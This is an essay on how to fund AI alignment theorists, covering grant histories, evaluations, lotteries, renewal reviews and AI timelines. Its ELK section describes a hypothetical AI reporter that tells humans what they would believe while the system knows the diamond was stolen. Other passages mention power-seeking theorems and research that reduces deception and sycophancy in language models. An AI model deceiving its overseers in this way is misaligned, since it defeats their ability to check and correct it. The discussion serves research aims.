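Alexander Turner's grants were smaller at first. He got $30,000 in 2020 to study when and why AI systems would seek power, $30,000 in 2021 to define side effects mathematically, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a fellowship. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for a full year. Habryka had strongly disagreed with Turner's research direction for most of that time, but kept finding more insight in the results than he expected. He thought it especially important to reward work that showed he was at least partly wrong. He also regretted that Turner's formal presentation of the power-seeking theorems had led people to read too much into them, and said Turner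 seemed to regret it too.

Logan Smith's case shows how much freedom a grantee could have, though he isn't a theorist. The fund paid him $40,000 every six months for two years for work described as building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. But according to Zhang and colleagues, he and his collaborators became known for their work on sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can more easily interpret. Anthropic published similar research at about the same time. Zhang, who isn't an expert in this line of work, counted it among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had given enough evidence for others to build on.

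The fund chose to write about these cases at length, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their highlighted grants probably aren't representative. Learning how often such grants work requires looking at the unremarkable ones too.

### Sempere's evaluation of 23 grants

In 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* sorted 23 recipients of grants from November 2018 and April 2019 by how well they had done. By then, each had had at least two years to produce something.

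| Result | Funding | Share of funding | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| About as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| **All grants evaluated** | **$803,650** | | **23** | |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%. He was disappointed at first, though he thought it might be right for a fund that is supposed to take risks. But in the table, eleven grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and the share would be 74% if the six with unknown outcomes had too.

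Those six matter a lot because they were also the largest, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. Sempere first assumed that a project with no trace online had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. This is a particular problem for theory, where someone may spend a year finding out that an idea doesn't work and never write it up.

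The evaluation has other limits that make its figures unreliable as a success rate for alignment theorists. Sempere worked alone, mostly from quick internet searches, and judged success against his own view of what was reasonable to expect. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and the fund had recently given him $41,337 for his own research. Many of the grants weren't for research, and the two assessments he published in full concern a YouTube channel about AI safety and a community centre in Moscow.

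One of his observations is relevant to theorists. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. Sempere thought this suggested a system in which people work for free until they have shown they can do the work, and noted that it has drawbacks. An obvious one is that it favours people with savings.

### Later attempts to check the results

An outside critic who reviewed the fund's database in 2024 complained in *Review of past grants* that EA Funds published its grants but not their results. The main example was a $100,000 grant in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the critic could find no mention of the game online. The manager responsible replied in the comments that he probably wouldn't make the grant today, and that he had made it when money was so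 plentiful that good projects were hard to find.

The critic also mentioned independent researchers who had published no papers. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed, since Wentworth, for example, publishes most of his work on online forums. In the same discussion, the fund's managers agreed that they should evaluate more of their past grants. They had commissioned some evaluations but were unhappy with the results.

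A list of outputs wouldn't show what the grants caused, because some recipients would have done the same work on savings or with another funder's money. Comparing what narrowly rejected and narrowly accepted applicants did over the next few years would be a fairer test. The Long-Term Future Fund knew which applicants it had narrowly rejected, and published disguised versions of such cases in *The grant decision boundary*, including a request for six months' pay to continue independent research on AI safety. The comparison would need the rejected applicants' cooperation, and some of them will have found other funders, but nobody seems to have tried it.

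### Working alone

Wentworth gives the most attractive account of working as an independent alignment researcher. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he says he sets his own agenda, spends about a day on each grant application, and usually hears back in about a month. At that rate, even someone living on six-month grants would spend only two days a year on applications, so the complaint that scientists waste their time writing proposals hardly applies.

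Uncertainty burdens researchers more than paperwork does. Someone on a six-month grant who wants no gap in their income has to reapply by about the fifth month, with only five months of work to show. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back in 29 days, but some waited much longer. One applicant in 2023 heard nothing for about four months, despite sending two emails, and the fund apologised. By then the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants it would otherwise have made, because it didn't know how much money it would have. A researcher could do everything well and still lose their income because the fund was short of money. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD.

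Working without colleagues is also hard in itself. *Reflections on my 5-month AI alignment upskilling grant* describes a grant for learning the field. The recipient had planned about 25 hours of deep work a week but managed fewer good hours, and most weeks felt that little was getting done. Looking back, the recipient was pleased with how much they had done overall and thought it would have taken far longer without the grant.

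The fund's managers worried about isolation as well. In 2021 Adam Shimi, who had a PhD in theoretical computer science, received $60,000 for a year of research that included trying to define what it means for a system to have goals. Adam Gleave, who assessed the application, said he set a fairly high bar for long periods of independent research because it is hard to be productive alone. He made an exception partly because Hubinger, then at MIRI, was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week.

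When the fund made its third grant to Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher who studies AI forecasting, the manager in charge listed the dangers of working independently for years. The worst was that the research might lose touch with what the field needs. Independent researchers also get little feedback, and other people are less likely to notice their work because no organisation circulates it. The manager thought McCaslin's research had so far stayed in touch with what the field needs, but had received less attention than it deserved.

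Independent researchers have had roughly the opposite of the penalty-free feedback in Manso's model. They may hear little about their work for months, and then the most important judgement they get also decides their income.

### Would an institute be better?

An institute could fix several of these problems by paying salaries between grants, handling tax and contracts, and having theorists work alongside colleagues who will tell them when an idea is confused. One fund manager, Thomas Larsen, encouraged a grant applicant to apply for jobs at research organisations because he thought people were generally more productive there. He still supported the grant, partly because those jobs were so competitive that the applicant probably wouldn't get one.

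The drawback is that an institute usually has its own view of what matters, and a theorist surrounded by colleagues with one agenda may adopt it quickly. In March's simulation, adopting the shared view quickly made the group less accurate. Institutes also have to raise money and can close or change direction. Placing people in institutes makes most sense if the institute promises several years of pay and lets them choose their own problems, as a university does for tenured staff. If it hires people on one-year contracts to work on its own agenda, they gain colleagues but lose the freedom that made independent work attractive.

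Cheaper arrangements might provide much of the benefit. Shimi's hour a week with Hubinger cost the fund nothing. A funder could pay for desks in a shared office, or pay an experienced theorist to criticise the work of five others, without deciding what any of them should study.

### Where an individual can apply in 2026

The Transformative AI Fund, which has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, still accepts applications from individuals, but its founders think the main shortage is of organisations. They argue that the field already has plenty of fellowships and courses for finding and training people. They also cite an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, far more than existing organisations could absorb. The fund started with about $1 million and expects grants above $300,000 to be rare.

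Most of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme started by Habryka. It expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Individuals can apply. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each donor decides how much to trust each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project share the cost. A theorist whose work few people understand may therefore need to convince only one evaluator, if a donor trusts that evaluator enough.

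Lightcone Commons borrowed this method from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists its recommendations by organisation, so most theorists would benefit only if they worked for one. But money has also reached individuals indirectly through the Long-Term Future Fund, which received $675,000 from Tallinn via the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021.

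Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funded individuals partly by supporting the Long-Term Future Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds much of Coefficient Giving's work, is now a donor in Lightcone Commons. Manifund, a smaller platform, has taken regranting further by giving chosen people their own budgets to grant at their discretion. A regranter who knows a theorist well can act quickly without persuading a committee, but can usually offer only what is left in that year's budget.

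### Short awards, even to trusted people

The table compares the longest support that the researchers above could count on at any one time with HHMI's.

| Recipient | Award | Length |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $35,000 | About 6 months, by his own plan |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | 6 months |
| Adam Shimi | $60,000 | 1 year |
| Alexander Turner | $220,000 | 1 year |
| Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000, with MIRI paying the other half of her stipend | 2 years |
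| HHMI investigator | About $11 million | 7 years, then 2 more if not renewed |

A researcher on six-month grants would have to win 13 renewals in a row to be funded for seven years. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the chance of winning all 13 would be about 25%.

One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the bar for a renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant, because the fund was willing to try things that would probably fail but didn't want to keep paying for them once they clearly had. HHMI, whose first reviews were lax, did nearly the opposite. Both funders tolerated failure, but a researcher funded by the Long-Term Future Fund could easily lose their income if a project failed.

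The fund's approach was defensible because it was dealing with many people it didn't know, and a six-month trial is a cheap way to find out who is good, much like the early-stopping strategy for projects. But the fund had no second stage in which those who had done well could stop reapplying. Hubinger's "sort of tenure" would have been that stage, but in practice it meant that the fund looked favourably on their next application for a short grant. Some of the fund's longest commitments went to students instead. The largest grant in the round that supported Wentworth was $250,000 for someone starting a PhD.

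The fund could hardly have offered more in July 2023, when paying one theorist $100,000 a year for seven years would have taken 70% of its reserves. The same commitment would take 70% of the Transformative AI Fund's starting money today. But the old fund was short of money partly because of how it chose to spend it. The $35 million it spent on more than 820 grants would have paid 50 theorists at that rate for seven years each.

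There is little evidence on whether long-term, person-based funding works for alignment theory, because hardly anyone has tried it. Managers have sometimes backed researchers whose direction they doubted, and good work has come from very small sums. Given what Myers and Tham found about job security, somewhat longer grants might not change much. Testing long-term funding properly would require a funder with enough money in hand to promise a few theorists at least five years of support, and to keep paying them even if the first two years produced nothing.

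## How can a funder choose theorists when progress is hard to judge?

Person-based funding only works if the funder picks the right people, and alignment theorists lack the kind of record that HHMI relies on. They publish much of their work on online forums, few people cite it, and experienced researchers disagree about whether entire lines of research have any value. A funder that can't tell good theorists from bad ones may support people for years just because they write confidently.

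The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) illustrates this disagreement well. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may have information that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the video would think it was safe. Researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the system's information. But a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would believe matches the one they want in every case people can check, so ordinary training can't distinguish the two.

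The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wants a solution that works even in the worst case. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for a strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexample". A participant in the contest found this strange, and thought it "much more natural to think about ELK proposals probabilistically", by asking how far each one reduces the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI questioned whether work like this addresses the hardest parts of alignment. If a theorist's method worked in most cases, ARC would have judged it a failure, the participant would have judged it a success, and Soares might have thought the whole exercise was aimed at the wrong problem.

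### Track records

A funder can judge theorists by their past work, which seemed to predict success in Sempere's evaluation. Some things can be checked without taking sides, such as whether the proofs hold and whether anyone has built on them. But this approach favours people with savings, and it misses people whose work looks unimportant to almost everyone at the time.

In *The Karikó problem*, Buck (2022) doubts that funding people instead of projects would have helped Katalin Karikó, whose research on messenger RNA later formed the basis of two COVID-19 vaccines. By 1995 she had spent about ten years on a problem that others thought unsolvable. NIH had rejected all her applications for this work, and the University of Pennsylvania had just demoted her. No funder looking for outstanding records would have picked her then. *Nature* and *Science* both later rejected the paper that eventually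 made her famous, which was published in 2005.

Buck proposes funding many more people with unpopular ideas. He thinks funding 10,000 people who looked like the young Karikó would be well worth it even if only one of them had comparable success. That may be true in medicine, but paying 10,000 theorists $100,000 each for one year would cost $1 billion. Alignment funders need some way to choose among candidates, even if it's a poor one.

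### Weaver's visits

Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for over 20 years, relied on getting to know scientists personally. In notes for new staff, which Nintil quotes, he advised them to meet fellowship candidates in their own laboratories, "sitting on stools and smoking with them", and talk about their work and families. He distrusted written references, because referees assume that everyone else exaggerates and do the same to be fair to their own candidate. His remedy was to spend years building close relationships with many hard-headed scientists, and ask them about young researchers so often that the foundation's files became a reliable record.

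Choosing people through personal knowledge could work quite well in alignment theory. The field is small enough for a funder's staff to meet most of the people in it, and a long conversation shows how someone responds to an objection, which a list of posts doesn't. But it takes a lot of staff time and favours people who are good company. Weaver thought personality was a proper thing to consider, and described a leading expert on the genetics of oak trees who had no job because he didn't take baths and swore violently. That worry is more reasonable for someone who has to run a laboratory than for a theorist who works alone. In a small field, the staff and the candidates are also likely to have friends in common, so personal knowledge can easily turn into favouritism.

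Weaver also told his staff to fund only people of unquestioned excellence and to treat any hesitation as a no. This rule would reject nearly everyone in alignment theory, because almost every theorist's excellence is doubted by researchers with rival agendas.

### One committee or five regranters?

Nominators can widen the search by suggesting people the staff have never met, but they suggest people they know and admire. If most of the nominators belong to one school of thought, most of the nominees will too, and a committee that considers only nominees can't correct the imbalance.

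Regranters with their own budgets should be more likely than a committee to fund unusual theorists. Suppose five people consider an excellent but unusual theorist, and each has a 20% chance of recognising the value of the work. A committee that needs three votes out of five would fund this person only about 6% of the time. If each of the five could make the grant alone, the theorist would be funded about 67% of the time.

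Weak applicants also get five chances, which is a drawback. If each regranter has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a weak applicant, 41% of weak applicants will get money from someone, compared with about 1% under the committee. That error rate may be acceptable for six-month grants but would be very expensive for seven-year awards. The calculation also assumes that the regranters judge independently. Five friends with the same views would behave much more like a single funder.

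### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers fund the clearly strong applications, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* explains that reviewers are better at recognising very good and very bad proposals than at ranking the "messy middle". It also says that a scientist spends about 200 hours on average writing a detailed proposal, so relying on shorter applications and luck could save a lot of time.

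Drawing lots stops the taste of one school of thought from deciding every close case. It would also create the comparison group that alignment funding has lacked. Saving time is a weaker reason to do it in alignment, where John Wentworth spends about a day on each application.

But someone still has to decide who enters the lottery. If reviewers can veto candidates from rival agendas, almost nobody will get in, and if any one reviewer can admit a candidate, the lottery will include many weak ones. A lottery for long awards is also hard on the losers, who may leave the field before the next draw. Alignment funders don't seem to have tried a lottery.

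### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

A funder can pay for good work after it is done instead of predicting who will do it. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals to solve ELK. A proposed way of training the reporter could win without being a full solution, as long as it withstood every counterexample ARC had already listed.

Some entrants imagined a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until the screen goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing wrong. Almost the same thing happens in the last two attempts, so an honest reporter would give similar answers about both, while a reporter that copies human beliefs would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". The entrants therefore proposed penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the system's internal state changes only a little. ARC replied that the system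 might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the internal state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter would have to switch suddenly too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its ELK contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The total, $274,000, would pay a theorist $100,000 a year for almost three years. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It later released a paper on how to formalise the presumption that things are independent, a problem it called central to its approach to ELK. It isn't clear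 whether any entries influenced that work.

The contest was probably more useful for finding people. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* described it as mostly a search for researchers ARC might hire, and ARC said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Many junior researchers used it as their first test of whether theory suited them. One entrant, who wasn't eligible for money, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000. Someone with no degree or contacts could have shown the same ability just as quickly. But ARC set the problem and judged the answers, so it found people who were good at ARC's kind of theory. A funder who shared Soares's doubts would have learned much less from the list of winners.

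Prizes also don't give researchers an income while they work. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019, and entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth. It did prompt some good writing. Without it, Vanessa Kosoy probably would have written the essay setting out her research agenda much later or not at all. But an observer who reviewed the first 16 awards noticed that the winners all seemed to work on alignment full-time or to have other financial support.

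It can also be hard to tell who deserves credit for a result. One person who won a prize for an early ELK proposal estimated that they would have been half as likely to have the idea without reading someone else's comment, and suggested that ARC give the commenter a quarter of the prize.

### Does early success decide who gets funded later?

Long awards to a few people make early choices matter more. To measure how far early success leads to later funding, the Research on Research Institute analysed more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in four countries (*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*). Of those who won early-career funding, 26% later won funding for established researchers from the same funder, compared with 15% of those turned down.

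Most of this gap reflects differences between the applicants. Among people who had only just won or only just missed out, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers didn't seem to favour previous winners, but winners were more likely to apply again. Within five years of a first application, an average applicant had a 36% chance of reapplying if they had won and a 29% chance if they had lost.

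Another theory is that rejection makes people stronger. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them, and reported that the losers who persevered published work with substantially higher impact over the next ten years. The RoRI team saw a similar pattern over five years, but suspects that differences in who reapplies explain it. If rejected scientists apply again only when their work is going well, while winners apply again regardless, the losers who reapply will look better even if rejection helped nobody. A reviewer of RoRI's full paper, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, added that a single Austrian funder seemed to account for the pattern.

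Vincent Traag, who led the study, wants funders to tell applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came and encourage them to try again, perhaps with some bridge funding. This would be cheap for an alignment funder, and it matters more in alignment because a theorist without a university post may have to leave the field after one rejection. Another reviewer suggested shorter awards so that more people get a chance to be lucky, but recognised that this would mean more applications and more stress. Shorter awards would also take away the security that encourages people to explore, so bridge funding looks like the better remedy.

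Whether to spread money widely is a separate question from whether to give people several chances. In the studies that Ricón reviews in Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, extra money usually buys less and less additional output. But when he compared NIH-funded scientists himself, a given sum produced 22% more papers in the top 1% if it went to half as many people. The larger grants may not have caused this, since better scientists attract more money. Whatever the answer for laboratories, a theorist can't use two salaries at once, so a funder with $1 million is mostly choosing between ten theorists for one year and one theorist for ten.

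### Canada's Foundation Grants

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the country's main public funder of health research, tried person-based awards on a large scale. In 2014 it launched Foundation Grants to give leading researchers long-term support and the flexibility to follow new lines of inquiry. The last 28 grants averaged C$2.9 million over seven years, according to IHToday's *CIHR – Foundation Grant: 2018-2019 competition results*. In the first stage of selection, the applicant's calibre counted for 75% of the score.

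The table, based on CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program*, compares the outcome with CIHR's ordinary project grants.

| Group | Share of Foundation applicants | Share of Foundation grant holders | Share of project applicants | Share of project grant holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, before CIHR intervened | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Researchers outside the U15 group of large research universities | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
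| Biomedical researchers | 60.3% | 69.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% |

These shares imply that applicants from outside the large universities were about a fifth as likely as those inside them to win a Foundation Grant, but nearly four-fifths as likely to win a project grant. The Hospitalist reported a related finding by Holly Witteman and colleagues, who studied almost 24,000 CIHR applications. Women had an 8.8% chance of success and men 12.7% when reviewers explicitly judged the person, compared with 12.1% and 12.9% when they judged only the project.

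Many researchers also thought the programme took too much of the budget, as CIHR's head acknowledged in a letter included in Dalhousie University's *Update on CIHR Foundation Grants program* (2017). That year CIHR excluded early-career researchers from the programme and moved C$75 million of its C$200 million to project grants. A review committee later advised keeping the programme with significant changes, but CIHR decided to end it. In CIHR's *Message from the President* (2019), Michael Strong gave the unequal distribution of grants as a main reason, along with the burden on reviewers. CIHR honoured its long commitments to existing holders in full.

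CIHR ended the programme without learning whether it produced better science. CIHR's *Operating Support Program Evaluation* (2023) couldn't assess the grants' performance beyond publication data, because the programme was too new and kept changing.

Supporters of person-based funding can fairly reply that this was a failure of selection, and is little evidence about the value of freedom or long terms. CIHR also closed the gender gap by inviting more women to the second stage when necessary. Women then made up 28.1% of applicants and 28.4% of grant holders, but CIHR didn't want to keep making this correction indefinitely. Not every funder has such a gap. A separate RoRI study of over 70,000 applications to 43 programmes found no clear evidence of systemic gender differences in success rates, though RoRI warned that equal rates can hide bias.

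The gap between institutions is harder to address, and more worrying for alignment, because independent theorists have no institution. A funder could hide applicants' names and affiliations from reviewers, but the field is so small that many reviewers would recognise the work anyway.

### A renewal review for theorists

A funder that can't choose theorists well at the start has to be able to stop funding them later. To review a theorist's work, it might ask them to choose a few results and defend them in person before critics from rival agendas. This might work better than counting papers, which would push theorists towards safe questions, or asking a single expert, whose answer would mostly reflect their opinion of the agenda. If the review goes badly, the funder could phase out its support gradually.

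The theorist could pick perhaps three results from the term and write a page on what each one changed. This limit removes the reward for publishing many small papers and gives the critics time to read the work properly. As with milestones, a proof that a promising approach fails should count as a result.

The critics could judge whether the results are correct, and whether they would matter if the agenda's assumptions were true. They wouldn't need to decide whether the agenda is the right one, since they have already chosen a different one. ARC's contest suggests a way to keep this fair. A critic who thinks a claim is wrong has to describe a specific case in which it fails, and the theorist can then answer. People who disagree about what alignment needs can often agree that a counterexample works. This helps less when the main result is a new definition, because people will then argue about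 which cases matter.

Critics should advise the funder but not vote, since some of them will be competing for the same money. The funder should also send the theorist the main questions in advance, so quick talkers don't have too much of an advantage.

Even careful reviewers will often be wrong. Suppose they judge theorists correctly 70% of the time. The table shows what would happen over two reviews if the funder ended support after one bad review, or only after two in a row.

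| Rule | Good theorists dropped | Weak theorists dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One bad review ends support | 51% | 91% |
| Two bad reviews in a row end support | 9% | 49% |

Waiting for a second bad review before ending funding protects most of the good theorists, but it also lets half of the weak ones keep their funding. That tradeoff is worth it if good theorists are rare and hard to replace. The table also assumes that errors in the two reviews are independent. Someone who disliked an agenda the first time will probably dislike it again, so the funder should use different critics for the second review.

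A funder can afford a phase-out because theorists cost little to support. Supporting ten of them for five years at $100,000 a year costs $5 million. If the funder renews six and pays the other four for two more years, the phase-out adds $800,000, or 16% of the original cost. The four would have time to find jobs or to persuade another funder that the critics were wrong.

In biology, HHMI has long used expert reviews several years apart, a lenient first review and a two-year phase-out. It is a weaker precedent for using rivals as critics, because its reviewers work in fields with much more agreement about what counts as a result. Nobody seems to have tested a review like this on alignment theorists. A funder could start with a trial in which critics from different research agendas score the same results separately, with no one's money at stake. If their scores were unrelated, drawing lots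 for renewals would be cheaper and no less accurate.

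## Do short AI timelines and AI that proves theorems change the choice?

Long awards make sense only if a theorist's work will still be useful in several years and the field will still need people to do it. Rapid AI progress makes both less certain. In November 2026, some well-known forecasters expected AI systems to overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027, and OpenAI's models had already produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Such progress weakens the case for exploration if theory becomes useless once these systems arrive, but strengthens it if the systems can build on what theorists have found.

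### How much time is there?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The term roughly means AI that an AI company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. The group's main new evidence is a report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

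Earlier in the year, a panel of AI experts gave much later dates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and the median date if that happened was 2050. The panel's definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

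The definitions explain part of the gap. A company could replace its researchers well before AI outperformed most lawyers and therapists. But automated researchers would presumably speed up the remaining progress, so the two groups still disagree substantially.

Neither group's record settles the matter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems with prizes of $1 million each. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September 2026. But Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's data on its own work, in which the length of research task that its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly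 from June to October than the fast forecasts implied.

Forecasts of short timelines also change a lot. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines had hardly changed, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027. A funder that set grant lengths by the latest forecast would have had to change them within one grant term.

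### The grant example when time may run out

In the earlier example of grant terms, the safe approach yields 1 unit per term. Exploring yields nothing in the first term and then an average of 1.6, if the funder forgives failure. Let s be the chance that each further term still matters, given that the one before it did. The second term has weight s and the third has weight s².

Over three terms, the safe approach yields 1 + s + s² and exploring yields 1.6(s + s²). Exploring is better only if s + s² exceeds about 1.67, which requires s to be above about 0.88. That threshold falls to about 0.68 with five terms and to 0.625 with no limit on the number of terms. If failure ends the funding, exploring is worse for every value of s.

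The forecasts fall on opposite sides of these thresholds. The panel's figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or about 2% a year. With one-year terms, that makes s roughly 0.98. If theory stops mattering once AI can replace researchers, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies an s of about 0.5 or lower for 2027. In that case, exploring isn't worthwhile no matter how long the grant lasts.

A funder that can't tell who is right should still lean towards exploring, because it gains more in the slow case than it loses in the fast one. Over seven one-year terms, exploring gains about 2.4 units if s is 0.98 and loses about 0.4 if s is 0.5. Exploring is therefore the better bet if the funder gives the slow forecast at least a 15% chance. That threshold assumes a unit of results is equally valuable in both cases. A funder might think results were worth ten times as much if AI arrives soon, because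 so few would be ready in time. It would then need to give the slow forecast about a 63% chance for exploring to be the better bet.

The argument for near-term projects assumes that very capable AI will arrive soon. If it arrives next year, the useful results will be ones a company can apply to its next model, such as a better way to detect deception. A theory that needs five more years of development would come too late.

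One reply is that early theory can guide later work, including work by AI. Suppose AI systems take over after the first term. The theorist who explored has produced nothing yet, but knows whether the new approach works. Whoever directs the AI systems can choose the better approach, so each term's worth of work yields 1.6 units on average instead of 1. Exploring produces more in total once the AI has done more than about 1.67 terms' worth of work, and systems that can replace researchers would do that much very quickly. However, they might be able to test the new approach themselves in an afternoon, in which case the theorist's term of exploring would have saved them only that afternoon.

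A proof in mathematical physics is some evidence for the reply. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no such groundwork for the other half of the problem, and guessed that a solution was "pretty far off". So AI supplied the labour that one theorist's programme had lacked for about 40 years. This is only one case, though, and the model might have found another route without Balaban's work.

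*Can we safely automate alignment research* instead suggests automating experimental research first. The automated researchers would test and improve ways of evaluating alignment research, which would make it safer to automate the parts that are harder to judge. A funder who found this convincing would put early money into experiments rather than theory.

### What AI systems can already do

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had gone at least a decade without major progress. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model produced the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, the proof-checking language. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that each result cost less than $2,000 in computing, and noted that nobody outside the company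 knew how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

OpenAI gave a partial answer on 6 October, when it released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. That is about 11 problems for each published family. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. If failed attempts used as much, each family took about 32 hours of computing, which is still very little for a research result.

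The quality of the manuscripts varied. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. But proving a theorem has become much easier than finding one that specialists want. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told New Scientist that he looked at 30 of the number theory papers and found seven of them relevant.

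In alignment, automated research has gone furthest where a benchmark can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems with language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents devised training methods and data that reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

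Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. For example, a model that started at 60% would reach 94% with the agents' method and 68% with the humans'. Anthropic credits the agents' result to repeated testing, so part of their lead may come from making more attempts. The agents' fixes also worked on models more than four times as large.

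These results are impressive, but they come from experiments in which the agents had a score to improve. The agents didn't have to decide what deception is or whether the benchmarks measured the kind that matters.

### Does choosing the problem stay scarce?

If AI can prove theorems cheaply, the scarce skill may be deciding which theorems and definitions are worth having. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from a study in which AI agents looked for ways to train strong models with weaker supervisors. It thinks that automated research is already practical when outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations.

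People also made the main choices behind the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI says its staff judged that problem the most promising, moved agents to it from other Millennium problems, and passed useful insights between groups of agents.

The Yang–Mills proof shows why the choice of statement matters. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the Millennium problem specifically excludes this kind of existence result unless someone also proves further properties. Running a million lines of code can't settle that dispute, and alignment theorists constantly face similar ones.

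The contrary view is that AI will soon choose the research questions too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this. AI can also help people choose before it can choose alone. A theorist with five candidate definitions could ask a model to check which have three desired properties, and spend the time saved working out whether those are the right properties.

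People probably still have an advantage at choosing definitions, but a funder shouldn't count on that lasting seven years. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will probably also do this part of AI research well by the end of 2027.

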